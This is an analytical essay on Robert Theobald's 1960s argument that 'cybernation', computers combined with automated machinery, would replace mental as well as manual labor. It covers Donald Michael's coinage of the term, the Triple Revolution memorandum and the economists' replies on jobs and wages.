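# Robert Theobald on cybernation: the 1960s claim that thinking machines would replace labor

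## Donald Michael's word and how Theobald took it up

Cybernation is a word from 1962 for the combination of automated machinery and computers. The economist Robert Theobald (1929–1999) argued that it differed in kind from the previous century and a half of mechanization, because powered machines had replaced only muscle, while the new systems would also take over repetitive mental work. If he was right, a large share of the people who wanted ordinary jobs would soon be unable to find them.

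Theobald was a consulting economist who wrote more for the general public than for other economists. His earlier books included *The Rich and the Poor* (1959) and *The Challenge of Abundance* (1961). He never joined a university, and he preferred the label "radical economist" to "futurist", according to *Robert Theobald*, a friend's memorial piece in The Christian Science Monitor. He took the word "cybernation", which became central to his argument, from Donald Michael.

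### One word for two classes of device

The social scientist Donald N. Michael wrote *Cybernation* (1962) as a report for the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in Santa Barbara, California. Michael sorted the new equipment into two classes. The first consists of devices that sense and move, doing automatically what a worker does with eyes and hands. People usually meant these when they spoke of "automation". The second consists of computers, which carry out routine or complex logical and decision-making tasks at great speed. By Michael's definition, both classes replace or improve on a human capacity.

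The two classes overlap, and Michael pictured a continuum. Machines that make objects are at one end, and computers that interpret complicated data are at the other. Mixed systems fall in between, such as an oil refinery where a computer controls the process using data from instruments. Michael also put routine data processing, such as tabulating census returns, in the middle. "Automation" fitted the first end of the range and "computers" the second. Michael explained in a footnote that repeating both terms was awkward and that using either one for the whole range caused confusion, so he invented "cybernation" to cover both. He did not say there that machinery and computers had fused into one new thing.

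Michael derived the word from "cybernetics", the mathematician Norbert Wiener's name for the study of communication and control in people and machines. Wiener had taken that name from the Greek for "steersman". Michael held that cybernetic theory underlay all systematic design of automation and computers. Its central idea is feedback, in which a device measures the result of what it has just done and corrects what it does next. Michael gave the example of an automatic lathe that gauged each part as it came off, reset its cutting tools to allow for wear, and replaced them once they had worn down to a set limit. It could run for five to eight hours with only an occasional check on the supply of parts.

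Michael was apparently the first to use the word in print. Dictionary.com dates the first record of *cybernation* to between 1960 and 1965, and the earliest quotation in the older Oxford English Dictionary entry, in a copy at oook.info, is the title of Michael's report. The entry's next quotation is from the British magazine Punch, which wrote on February 7, 1962 that cybernation "is becoming a dirty word in America". Five weeks into the year is early for a new word to have acquired a bad name in America and for a British magazine to have noticed, so either the report became known quickly or the word was already in use when Michael wrote. A dictionary's first quotation is only the earliest that its readers happened to find, but Michael wrote outright that he was inventing the term, and no rival claim has turned up.

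### Michael's hedge

Michael wrote that there was "a very good possibility" that automation was "so different in degree as to be a profound difference in kind". He opened his argument by rejecting as misleading the view, common to optimists and pessimists, that automation was simply the latest stage in a long history of labor-saving. His claim was more cautious than much of what other writers later built on it.

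Michael's first argument for this was more about how work is organized than about thinking. He quoted the consultant John Diebold, who saw the novelty in treating an entire production or information-handling process as one integrated system instead of a series of steps. Michael explained that one could automate the building trades by inventing a mechanical bricklayer, but that designers would more likely change the house so that nobody had to lay bricks. Electronics manufacturers had already done something similar. They automated by adopting printed circuits, which largely eliminated the wiring, rather than by building a machine to wire the old circuits. These are good examples of how a job can disappear even if no machine can do it. They are weaker evidence of a difference in kind, since manufacturers had been redesigning products to suit their machines long before computers.

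Michael also thought that organizations would have little choice about automating. His report quoted, from U.S. News and World Report, an official of a large electrical company who said that the only questions left were how far to automate and how fast, because "If you don't, your competition will." The federal government was already using 524 computers. Managers would gain tighter control, more freedom in where to place their plants, and fewer employees to manage, with fewer union negotiations and over-long coffee breaks. Michael added that the country would need cybernation to keep output growing, because he expected some 80 million more people within twenty years and a labor force only 20 percent larger. In this argument machines make up for a shortage of workers, which is a little hard to reconcile with the report's chapter on unemployment.

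### The machines of 1962 and a twenty-year forecast

The TransfeRobot stood near the automation end of Michael's continuum. Its maker, U.S. Industries, sold it for $2,500 as the first general-purpose automation machine available off the shelf. It had an arm, an actuator and a self-contained electronic controller, and a factory could fit it with different fingers and jaws. At the Westclox plant in La Salle, Illinois, it oiled eight precision bearings simultaneously in one second as clock assemblies passed on a conveyor. At the Underwood typewriter plant in Hartford, it picked up a small component and set it into a close-fitting nest for the next operation. In a car factory, it fed steering parts to a trimming press and controlled the press. The same device could do all three jobs, unlike the single-purpose lines of the 1950s.

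Michael's list of what computers could do was longer and more mixed. He reported that they analyzed portfolios for brokers, worked out the best combination of crops and livestock for a farm, and "flew" unbuilt rockets and airplanes. They kept inventories and printed new orders as stock ran down. They also composed music, translated "tolerably if not perfectly", and wrote what Michael called mediocre television dramas by shuffling segments of plot. Smaller machines no longer needed a programmer at hand because a businessman with a few hours of training could plug in a prerecorded instruction tape.

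Machines that learned were more important for the argument. Michael took his main example from a recent paper by Wiener, who wrote that game-playing programs had reached a fair amateur standard at chess. In checkers, they could clearly beat the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play. Wiener explained that the range of factors a program could consider might be fixed, but the program changed the weight it gave to each with experience, and this was enough to produce tactics that its programmer had not foreseen.

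The other example was the Perceptron, designed by Frank Rosenblatt, which learned to recognize shapes it had seen before, generalize from them and pick out similar ones. Nobody could predict how well it would recognize things while it was still learning. Michael expected later versions to hear as well as see.

Michael then wrote that there was "every reason to believe" that within two decades machines outside the laboratory would do creditable original thinking, comparable to that of most middle-level staff whose jobs are supposed to require thought. His general assumptions for the whole paper were no great change in international relations or social attitudes, a weapons industry of about the same importance, continued growth of population and cities, and major discoveries in other fields such as psychology and medicine. None of them concerns how programs would get from playing checkers to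 doing a middle manager's work. Checkers has fixed rules, a small board and a clear result, which office work lacks. Michael described no intermediate steps and gave no test for whether a machine had reached the middle level. His forecast may still have been a reasonable guess, but the machines he described showed only that programs could learn and could surprise their makers.

A few paragraphs later, he was less guarded than in his opening lines and wrote that the capabilities of these devices "are unlimited". He also borrowed Wiener's warning that a designer may lose track of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions, and so may not know enough to step in before harm is done. On this view, having built the machine was no reassurance, because people might not stay cleverer than what they had built.

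Early readers took up both Michael's term and his concern. Mattick (1962), a Marxist critic of the American economy, restated the fear that cybernation differed in kind from earlier mechanization, but pointed out that machines had continuously displaced labor while the work force kept growing. *Cybernation*, a review of Michael's pamphlet in the left-wing magazine Dissent, repeated his two-part definition but dropped his caution. The reviewer wrote that the real question would very soon be whether industrial workers would have any hours of work at all, then conceded that this might be too extreme.

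### Theobald's texts and the Triple Revolution

Theobald approached the subject through economics. On May 11, 1963, the weekly magazine The Nation devoted an entire issue to his nine-chapter essay on abundance, which came out later that year as a book, *Free Men and Free Markets*. According to The Nation's *This Week in ‘Nation’ History*, Theobald held that economics had always been the art of distributing scarce resources, but that technology was making abundance the main problem. He predicted that unemployment would rise, above all among the unskilled, older workers and young people looking for a first job, and that "no conceivable rate of economic growth" would prevent it. He thought retraining and unemployment insurance would not be enough, and wanted an unconditional income for every citizen.

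By March 1964 at the latest, Theobald had signed a document that used Michael's word. That month the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, with copies to the leaders of both parties in Congress and to the Secretary of Labor. Its chief initiator, W. H. Ferry, drew in large part on Theobald's ideas. Ferry was vice-president of the Fund for the Republic, the organization behind the Santa Barbara center. The printed text lists signers but no drafters. Twenty-six people signed the covering letter, including the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, *Scientific American* publisher Gerard Piel, the auto worker and author James Boggs, and two young leaders of Students for a Democratic Society, Todd Gitlin and Tom Hayden. Myrdal added that he agreed broadly, "though not entirely so".

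The three revolutions were in weaponry, human rights and cybernation, and the memorandum is mostly about cybernation. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution wrote that the combination of the computer with the self-regulating machine was producing "a system of almost unlimited productive capacity" that needed less and less human labor. Most people could buy goods only because someone paid them for work, an arrangement the committee called the "income-through-jobs link". The committee expected that as machines took over production, displaced workers would lose their wages, demand would fall short, and factories would stand partly idle while people went without. It concluded that the link had become the main limit on output, and it asked the government to guarantee every individual and family an adequate income as a matter of right.

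For the years of transition, "The Triple Revolution" added a more familiar program: 100,000 additional teachers a year, at least $2 billion a year of public works, up to a million low-cost homes annually, rapid transit, and tax reform. Most of the signers thought that public spending could still create many ordinary jobs for a while, even if it could not restore full employment. Theobald and Boggs would not endorse the program. They argued in a footnote that machines, not people, would fill new openings in conventional work, so the program suited the old economy of scarcity better than the transition to abundance.

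Lee C. White, Assistant Special Counsel to the President, answered for the White House on April 6. He thanked Ferry for a letter of March 19 (the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution printed it with the date March 22) and listed what Johnson was already doing: the War on Poverty, a committee on the economic effects of changes in defense spending, and a request to Congress for a commission on technological change. He politely declined to argue, praising the Ad Hoc Committee's "completely fresh look" at these matters and promising "thoughtful consideration" without mentioning a guaranteed income. In its covering letter, the Ad Hoc Committee had already commended the War on Poverty and the new commissions, but said that such tactics seemed bound to fall short.

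The memorandum had more success outside the government. Advertising Age printed it in full in April 1964, and the committee reused the magazine's type for its own pamphlet. *To get the whole world out of bed*, an unfriendly article in the conservative journal Modern Age, conceded that people already seemed to treat the memorandum as a "bench mark" for proposals to help the poor. Martin Luther King Jr. still used its threefold scheme and the word "cybernation" in a sermon in Washington on March 31, 1968.

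In *Cybernation and Human Rights*, published in the magazine Liberation in August 1964, Theobald (1964) began by denying that he said "cybernation" merely to sound new. He kept "automation" for the inflexible production line that turns a block of metal into a finished engine block, and used "cybernation" for a computer controlling automated machinery. He does not mention Michael or Wiener in this explanation, and the memorandum does not credit Michael either. Theobald could hardly have been unaware of the source, since the committee used the mailing address printed on Michael's pamphlet, Box 4068 in Santa Barbara. Parts of the Liberation essay also match the memorandum almost word for word, including a passage on the older worker who calls himself "retired" and whose social security status any new job would affect. This fits the account of Theobald as the main source of the committee's ideas,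 although he could equally have borrowed from the memorandum, which dates from March, when he wrote the August essay.

Theobald used the word more narrowly than Michael did. Michael counted a computer that tabulated social security records as cybernation, even with no factory attached. Theobald reserved the term for computers and machinery working as one system. Dictionary.com defines *cybernation* as the use of computers to control automatic processes, which is much closer to Theobald's sense than to Michael's.

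## The argument that replacing mental work makes cybernation different in kind

Theobald's argument began with his distinction between automation and cybernation. In his 1964 essay for Liberation, he wrote that an automated line like the one for engine blocks could put only a limited number of people out of work because it was inflexible. Adding a computer removed that limit, he argued, because it was "effectively a machine which will make decisions" and could redirect the machinery when the work changed.

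A few people sitting at computers could then run a system of interlocking machines. Maintenance would not employ many more, because the newest machines could nearly repair themselves. Cybernation would therefore challenge the supremacy of the human mind as surely as the industrial revolution had overcome the supremacy of muscle. Fairly soon, machines would take over all repetitive production tasks, physical and mental. Theobald reported that some authorities, whom he did not name, expected conventional work to need only 10 or even 2 percent of the labor force. He called the aim of finding a job for everybody obsolete, and he thought a large proportion of people born in the 1950s and 1960s would never hold an ordinary job.

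The claim about repairs was exaggerated even in 1964. Michael had described large computers that showed which component had failed, so that someone could pull it out and plug in a new one. He expected this to reduce the demand for repairers but not eliminate it.

The claim about flexibility was better founded, though Theobald put it loosely. Michael Harrington, who also signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, was more exact in *Statues of Daedalus* (1965). He counted machines that correct themselves by feedback as mere automation, and kept "cybernation" for automated machines that could respond to "a near infinity of contingencies" because they were connected to computers. On this account, cybernation differs from automation in the range of situations a machine can handle. That is a difference of degree, and a computer that can cope with every variation in an oil refinery may still be useless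 anywhere else.

Theobald argued that if the economy will need fewer and fewer workers, it is nonsensical to make the right to an income depend on finding a job. He therefore proposed a guaranteed income, under which every American would have a constitutional right to enough money to live with dignity, and no agency or court could suspend or limit that right. He welcomed the loss of toil, comparing it to "the lifting of the curse of Adam". Nilsson (1984) reasoned similarly in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* that most people would rather do something other than their present jobs, so they ought to welcome machines that eliminate work. The economist Robert Heilbroner, whose name is also on the memorandum, did not object to a guaranteed income in the long run, but thought the long run "still a long way off". Theobald (1966) replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books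 that Heilbroner should show a little nerve and make up his mind. Heilbroner's hesitation seems reasonable, because this case for a guaranteed income depends on jobs disappearing for good, and the existence of decision-making computers does not establish that they will.

### Which computers, and which mental work

Theobald's definition is too narrow to support his conclusion. A bank that moves its accounts onto a computer has no machinery for the computer to control, so by his definition it has not cybernated. But most employed Americans worked outside factories in 1964, so no change confined to factories could have cut the need for labor to 10 percent.

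Michael's broader term fits the conclusion better. He expected that within two decades a computer would identify customers by their fingerprints and check their credit, making bank tellers unnecessary. He also quoted a forecast that operating rules would come to govern much of middle managers' day-to-day decision-making. Theobald could have repaired his argument by leaving out the machinery and relying only on the computer. The contrast with the engine-block line would still hold, because the same computer can do payroll in the morning and inventory in the afternoon.

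He was also inconsistent about how much of the mind he expected machines to match. "Supremacy" suggests that they would surpass people at thinking in general, but his next sentence predicts only the loss of "repetitive" tasks. If machines take only the work that can be reduced to explicit rules, many clerks and machine operators will lose their jobs, and people with little schooling may find no other work they can do. This is serious, and it fits Theobald's remarks that the economy had no role for high school dropouts and less and less place for people over fifty-five. But it does not show that there will be too few jobs overall, because some of the displaced workers, and probably more of their children, could move into work that is not repetitive. Nobody could make that move if machines surpassed people at every kind of thinking, but Theobald's essay contains no evidence that they would.

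His comparison with muscle also favors the weaker claim, because the industrial revolution replaced more than muscle. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, retells a story from the inventor Charles Babbage about the French mathematician Prony, who came across *The Wealth of Nations* and realized he could use the division of labor to calculate tables of logarithms. Babbage, writing in the 1830s, concluded that a machine might take over some of this intellectual work as well.

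Langlois also quotes Herbert Simon, a social scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who thought that by 1960 people had lost their advantage over machines as a source of energy and in many "simple and repetitive eye-brain-hand sequences". They were still better at general problem solving, at using their hands and senses flexibly, and at walking over rough ground. Engines had surpassed muscle, but plenty of manual work remained because most of it needed somebody to see what the hands were doing. By the same reasoning, machines could take over repetitive calculation and still leave plenty of mental work, so Theobald needed a further reason to conclude that people would have no other work to move into.

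### Who gets the new jobs

Machines had been displacing people for a century and a half without ending employment. When a machine made a product cheaper, customers bought more of it or spent their savings on something else. The extra production required workers, because the machine that had eliminated the old jobs could not do the new ones. In *The Economics of Cybernation*, Mattick (1962) cited a favorite example of the optimists, Renault of France, which automated more intensively after the war than any other carmaker in Europe and tripled its workforce. Mattick accepted the example but pointed out that Renault was selling into a growing market, and that in a stagnant one the same machines would have eliminated jobs.

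Critics of the automation scare often accused worried writers of forgetting that customers might buy more. Chicago Booth's *Don't Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage* describes the reasoning these critics objected to, that if a machine doubles a worker's hourly output of widgets, only half as many jobs will remain. This follows only if the total number of widgets is fixed. Heilbroner did expect a ceiling on total demand. In a letter to The New York Review of Books of May 26, 1966, Simon asked whether Heilbroner really believed the two of them would have difficulty spending $14,000 a year, the average income Simon projected for 1986.

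None of this applies to Theobald's argument, because he thought that Americans would buy far more if they had the money. His conclusion depends on the premise that machines would take the new openings in conventional work, which is also the premise of the footnote he and Boggs added to the memorandum of the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution. If this is true, the old remedy of growth fails even if customers buy more every year, because growth adds hours of machine time instead of jobs. Theobald could therefore say that no conceivable rate of growth would prevent unemployment from rising.

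The premise also explains why he and the mainstream economists failed to address each other's arguments. An essay in The New York Review of Books of August 26, 1965, named Theobald as an opponent and quoted an economist who asked whether anyone believed there would still be unemployment if the country got into another war like Korea. The essay argued that more spending would create jobs for everyone who wanted them. This is a good argument about the machines of 1965, which could not have done most of that work. It does not show what would happen once machines can do the work, because it depends on the assumption that employers would fill the openings with people.

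The premise holds only if an employer can put a machine on a new task about as quickly and cheaply as a newly hired person. A programmable computer makes this more plausible than an engine-block line does, but Theobald's word "repetitive" counts against it. Work tends to be least routine when it is new, because nobody has yet worked out the rules. If machines can do only repetitive tasks, people will do the new work first, and machines will take it over after someone has reduced it to a procedure. Employment then depends on whether new tasks appear faster than machines take over the old ones. Theobald and Boggs gave no reason in their footnote for thinking that machines would take over tasks faster than new ones appeared. If machines can learn an unfamiliar job as readily as a person can, the premise is true however fast new tasks appear.

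The word "conventional" makes the footnote harder to test. Theobald and Boggs added that people would turn to new forms of "work" and "leisure", with both words in quotation marks. If someone pays for these new forms of work, they are jobs in the ordinary sense, and part of the disagreement is only about what to call them.

### Mattick's objection that capital is scarce

Mattick was answering Michael's report when he wrote in 1962, but his objection also applies to Theobald's essay. He thought that writers on cybernation looked at what machines could do and rarely asked how much of it the economy could afford. He cited the economist Simon Kuznets, who distinguished potential from actual technological change. According to Kuznets, a society uses only part of the technology available to it, mainly because capital and entrepreneurial ability are limited. In some industries, such as chemicals,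 automation had raised the equipment per production worker five or even ten times. Mattick argued that to cybernate everything, a country would have to replace almost all its existing equipment, which had taken generations of labor to build. Under capitalism, firms would do this only where it protected their profits.

Mattick expected unemployment to grow, but more slowly than the technology allowed. He thought the country would probably never reach 20 million unemployed, because political movements would change society first.

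Mattick's objection is stronger against Theobald's timing than against his conclusion. Scarce capital can delay the replacement of workers for decades, but it cannot prevent it if the machines keep getting cheaper. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution maintained that a durable machine might already cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced. This was the best case, and the committee gave no typical figure. A firm that could buy at that price would need little capital and would recover it in about four months, ignoring running costs. Mattick himself allowed that the new technology might eventually need less capital per unit of output than the old.

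### Simon's reply and the price of a person's work

Simon conceded far more about the machines than Mattick did. According to the forecast-tracking website AGIRecord, he wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that he expected machines to be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years, which goes well beyond repetitive tasks. Yet he denied that there would be mass unemployment. In his 1966 letter he wrote that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment, and that markets could handle most of the adjustment.

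One reason capable machines need not end employment is comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it. Suppose a machine is better than a person at making two products, A and B.

| In one hour | Units of A | Or units of B | B given up for each A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Person | 2 | 1 | ½ |

The machine is five times as productive as the person in A and twenty times as productive in B. Each hour it spends on A means 20 fewer units of B, or 2 fewer for each unit of A. The person gives up only half a unit of B for each unit of A. Total output is therefore higher if the person makes A and the machine has more time for B. As long as machine hours are scarce, the person has something useful to do, even though the machine could do it better.

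The problem is that the machine's rental price limits the person's wage. An employer who wants 2 units of A can hire the person for an hour or rent the machine for a fifth of an hour, so no employer will pay the person more than a fifth of the machine's hourly rental. That limit is $10 an hour if the machine rents for $50 an hour, and $1 if it rents for $5. A critic of the argument, writing at Econlib, made the general point that any creature that can do anything useful has a comparative advantage in something, but what it earns that way can fall "arbitrarily low".

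A low money wage does not always mean a low real wage. If machines make some of both products and competition keeps prices down to cost, a unit of A sells for a tenth of the machine's hourly rental and a unit of B for a twentieth. An hour of the person's work then buys 2 units of A or 4 of B, whatever the rental is. Without the machine, that hour would have produced only 1 unit of B. Pay collapses only relative to things the machines do not make cheaper, such as land, and perhaps energy if the machines use a lot of it. A person earning $1 an hour can afford plenty of B and still be unable to rent a room.

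The early writers on cybernation saw parts of this. Mattick quotes Norbert Wiener's warning that workers who compete with automatic machines "must accept the economic conditions of slave labor". Wiener expected worse unemployment than in the 1930s, but workers who accept those conditions have jobs and are very poor. Michael thought people might eventually cost no more than machines, because so many would be competing for jobs. He doubted that service workers would ever be that cheap. Unions would organize to protect them, and many managers would rather invest in machines than deal with strikes and higher wages. In that case, jobs disappear because pay stays above the price of a machine. Whether cheap machines lead to unemployment or to low wages depends largely on unions and wage laws, and to that extent Simon was right about institutions.

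He also had an argument that wages would rise. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) sets it out from the first chapter of his book. In Simon's model there is one good, which people can either consume or use as capital, and labor is the only thing in fixed supply. Let *a* be the hours of labor and *b* the capital needed for one unit of the good, *w* the hourly wage and *r* the rate of interest. With the price of the good set at 1, competition makes cost equal to price:

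*wa* + (1 + *r*)*b* = 1

If *a* and *b* are each 0.5 and interest is 10 percent, capital costs 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for half an hour of labor, a wage of 0.9 an hour. If a new method cuts the labor needed to 0.4, the same 0.45 pays for less labor and the wage rises to about 1.13. If it cuts the capital to 0.4 instead, the wage rises to 1.12. Simon concluded that as long as the interest rate is constant, better technology can only raise real wages. He allowed one exception, a method that saves labor by using so much more capital that capital becomes scarce and interest rates rise sharply.

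Theobald's premise fits that exception. Suppose that a new method needs no labor and 0.8 of capital. At 10 percent interest, it costs 0.88 to make something that sells for 1, so everyone with capital wants to use it. The return on capital rises to 25 percent, where the profit disappears. More saving does not lower the return, because the method needs no workers and so cannot run short of them. A firm that still employs people must now pay 0.625 for its capital, which leaves 0.375 for half an hour of labor, so the wage falls from 0.9 to 0.75 an hour. If the new method needs only 0.5 of capital, as much as the old one, nothing is left for wages. Simon's result holds for machines that help people produce, but fails once machines can produce everything, including more machines, without people.

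Economists have since reached both conclusions with fuller models. According to Digitopoly, Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning rediscovered Simon's result in 2019 in a more general form. They found that new technology is unlikely to lower every worker's wage, and that it raises the average wage if capital goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods. In a comment on the article, the economist Ben Moll replied that the result does not hold in a model he built with Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo. In their model, people save more only if interest rates rise, so a surge in demand for machines makes capital more expensive.

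Simon began his chapter with horses, which had comparative advantages too. The forum post *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts the American horse population in 1960 at 85 percent below its peak. For Simon, the important difference was that the number of horses depended on the market and fell soon after demand for them did, while the number of people need not follow demand for their labor. But if the number of workers stays the same while demand for them falls, either pay has to fall or unemployment has to rise. The owners of the machines would meanwhile be producing more than ever, so Theobald's case for an income that does not depend on work could apply even if everybody had a job.

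## The figures and factory examples of the 1960s

Theobald and his co-signers on the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution thought cybernation was already changing the economy, and they used government statistics to show it. They dated cybernation's "first visible upsurge" to 1960. Over the next three years, output per hour worked rose by more than 3.5 percent a year, well above both the postwar and the longer historical average. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent throughout the decade, with rates of about 15 percent among teenagers and 30 percent among black teenagers. The committee estimated that more than 8 million people wanted jobs and had none, compared with the official count of 4 million.

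The 8 million is the least reliable of these numbers. The committee rightly pointed out that the official count left out people who had given up looking for work. It added that nearly 4 percent of the labor force, or close to 3 million people, wanted full-time work and could find only part-time jobs. But those people were working, and the committee described its 8 million as people who were not. For the total to reach 8 million without them, some 4 million people must have given up looking or been idle in depressed farming and mining areas. The only count Theobald cited was of at least 350,000 young men who had stopped looking. Harrington put the number driven out of the labor market at possibly a million and a half, and total involuntary idleness, including underemployment, at around 9 percent, which comes to between 6.5 and 7 million people.

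When the official unemployment rate fell to 5.1 percent in 1964, Theobald attributed the decline mainly to "discouragement and defeat". On this reading, either a rise or a fall in unemployment would be evidence of cybernation. The number of jobs is a better test. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who named Theobald as an opponent in an August 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books, reported that employment grew by 1.5 million in 1963 and 1964 while the labor force grew by 1.2 million. Discouragement may have kept some people out of the labor force, but it cannot explain the additional jobs.

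The committee also wrote that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957–1962 "through its own efforts". This figure probably comes from a table in the government's 1964 Manpower Report. Ben Seligman, another signer and the research director of a retail workers' union, summarized the table in *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary, but gave the period as 1957 to 1963. Federal, state and local governments accounted for 46 percent of the new jobs, government procurement for 19 percent, nonprofit institutions for 16 percent, and part-time jobs from private demand for 14 percent. The remaining 5 percent, or 215,000, were full-time jobs that industry had created by itself. The committee's figure therefore leaves out some 600,000 part-time jobs and another 800,000 that depended on government orders. Private hiring was still weak, but either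 labor-saving machines or customers with too little money could explain that.

### The estimate of 10 or even 2 percent

Theobald's most extreme figure, the 10 or even 2 percent of the labor force needed for conventional work, has no known source. A similar passage in the Modern Age article on the memorandum describes 10 percent of the *population* producing everything the nation needed. That would have been about 19 million people, or a quarter of the labor force, so mistaking it for 10 percent of the labor force would understate the number of workers by more than half.

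Some experts were alarmed. In *On the Explosion of Automation*, the RAND Corporation mathematician Richard Bellman (1964) predicted an "acceleration of acceleration" that would reach far up the white-collar scale. But he gave no percentage, and he expected displaced people to retrain for other work, particularly in personal services. He also thought the situation would be just as serious without the computer, because longer-lasting razor blades, light bulbs and nylon stockings would eliminate jobs too. This is hard to reconcile with Theobald's view that the computer made the difference.

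### Seligman's arithmetic

Total output is the number of workers multiplied by what each of them produces. If output per worker rises by 3.6 percent and total output stays the same, employers need about 3.5 percent fewer workers. Seligman applied the 3.6 percent to a private labor force of 60 million and concluded that the country needed 2.1 million new jobs a year just to keep unemployment from rising. Young people entering the labor force required another 1.5 million, or 2.5 percent of 60 million. Output therefore had to grow by about 6 percent a year:

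1.036 × 1.025 ≈ 1.062

If output grew by only 4 percent, there would be about 230,000 more jobs, and nearly 1.3 million of the new entrants would not find work. *Gloomy Reading on Automation*, a 1964 article in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, cited a report from that year with a similar total of 3.75 million new jobs a year until 1970, including enough to lower unemployment to 4 percent.

Six percent is probably too high, because Seligman counted all young entrants against private employment, although by his own account governments had directly provided nearly half of the recent growth in jobs. The committee thought that national product had to rise by $30 billion a year, or between 4 and 5 percent, to keep unemployment from rising. Bell put the required growth at 4.5 percent and noted that the economy had achieved this in only three of the previous eight years.

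These calculations come out the same whether machines replace physical or mental work. A 3.6 percent rise in output per worker has the same effect whether it comes from a computer doing the bookkeeping, a bigger shovel digging the coal, or a foreman speeding up the line. Cybernation could change the result only by making productivity grow faster. On Seligman's figures, productivity growth had risen from about 3 percent a year in 1947–1960 to 3.6 percent. The extra 0.6 percentage points amount to 360,000 jobs a year, about a quarter of the number needed by young people entering the work force.

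It is also unclear whether computers caused the acceleration. The period was only three years long and began with a recovery from recession, when firms usually raise output before they hire. Bell also broke down the postwar figures by sector. Productivity had grown fastest in agriculture, at 5.7 percent a year from 1947 to 1959, because underemployed people left the farms for better-paid factory jobs. It had grown by only 2.5 percent a year in manufacturing, where most of the automated machinery was.

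Donald Michael replied in The New York Review of Books that averages were bound to conceal the effects of cybernation while it was still new. He quoted Secretary of Labor Willard Wirtz's remark that a man with one foot on a hot stove and the other in a freezer is, on the average, comfortable. The point is fair, but it also weakens the memorandum, because the committee had offered the same kind of average as evidence that the revolution was under way.

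The committee's explanation of unemployment was easier to test. It argued that machines were improving too fast for many people to keep up, and cited Wirtz's statement that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high school diploma. This comparison is unclear, since a machine that could do one clerk's job could not necessarily do any other job open to a high school graduate. But if machines were shutting less educated people out of jobs, unskilled workers should have made up a growing share of the unemployed. According to Bell, the economist Robert Solow found that each occupation's and industry's share of unemployment had not changed over the previous ten years. Differences between regions had not grown between 1950 and 1960 either. Unemployment had risen more or less everywhere, as one would expect if demand was too low across the whole economy.

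### Elevators, engine blocks and the census

Because so little was visible in the totals, writers on cybernation relied heavily on examples from individual workplaces. Michael reported that the Census Bureau had needed 4,100 statisticians for its tabulations in 1950 and only 50 in 1960. The Bell System, the telephone company, was handling 50 percent more calls than ten years earlier with 10 percent more employees. Automatic elevators had displaced 40,000 operators in New York. Harrington added that in 1964 ten men could make as many engine blocks as 400 men had made in 1954. Two workers could make a thousand radios a day, which had taken 200 a few years before.

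Only the census case clearly involves a computer doing mental work. An automatic elevator does not need a computer, and Theobald himself used the engine-block line as an example of what he called mere automation. Infostory's *The Challenge of Automation, 1965* (2017) quotes a Newsweek report that New York had lost 5,000 elevator operators since 1960, and notes that "automation" then often meant electromechanical devices comparable to a dishwasher.

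The Milwaukee-Matic, a machine tool that followed coded instructions, was closer to what Theobald had in mind. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* quotes a union official at a plant that had installed one, who said the plant no longer needed 40 percent of its toolmakers or half of its machine operators. But the country had 180 of these machines, and if each replaced 18 workers, they would have eliminated about 3,200 jobs.

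A single case can prove that a machine is able to do a job, but judging the effect on employment also requires knowing how common the job is and whether the employer is growing. Harrington's engine-block figures imply that output per man rose by about 45 percent a year for a decade. Yet according to union economists whom Bell cited, the whole car industry made as many cars in 1963 as in 1955 with 17 percent fewer workers, a gain of about 2.4 percent a year. Machining engine blocks was evidently a small part of making a car. The Bell System was hiring, and its gain works out at just over 3 percent a year, roughly the postwar average for the private economy.

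The best evidence about computers in offices came from the federal government, which used more of them than anyone else. The Civil Service Commission surveyed ten agencies with 1,325,000 employees and found that computers had displaced 1,628 people in three years. The agencies reassigned 77 percent of them at the same level, and at most 2 percent, or about 33 people, lost their jobs. The survey could not count clerks whom the agencies would have hired without computers, and a growing employer can absorb displaced workers more easily than a shrinking one. Even so, 33 job losses is very few compared with predictions that computers would replace most office workers.

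In January 1965, Charles Silberman of Fortune magazine published "The Real News About Automation", which attacked all the alarmist writing on the subject. His main finding, which Bell quoted, was that no major American industry had a fully automated process a decade after computers arrived, and he saw no immediate prospect of one. According to Kirkus Reviews, Silberman's book *The Myths of Automation* accused Michael and the Ad Hoc Committee of having "grossly exaggerated the economic impact of automation".

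His opponents were suspicious of the timing. Dissent's *Real News and Automated Villains* complained that Look, Fortune and The New York Times had all published glowing stories on the new technology within a few days, and called the stories distorted and ignorant. Michael gave a better answer when he wrote that no serious student expected fully automated industries soon, and that unemployment would be desperately serious long before industry got that far. Silberman's finding rules out the idea that factories were already running without people, but a plant can dismiss half its workers without becoming fully automatic.

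Bell also cited a Labor Department study of 36 large industries that employed almost half of civilian workers. It predicted that computers would control production in only 14 of them over the next decade, and eight of those, such as oil refining, were already highly mechanized. Michael objected that nobody could forecast so precisely how fast an industry would cybernate. He was probably right, but his own twenty-year forecasts had the same weakness.

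### Abundance and scarcity

Theobald's other major claim was that the economy could already produce far more than people could buy. He put the unused capacity at $60 billion a year and quoted U Thant, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, as saying that resources no longer limited decisions in developed countries. In the spring of 1965, the writer Nat Hentoff drew on Theobald's ideas in Partisan Review's *New Radicalism* debate and called full employment an "illusory goal".

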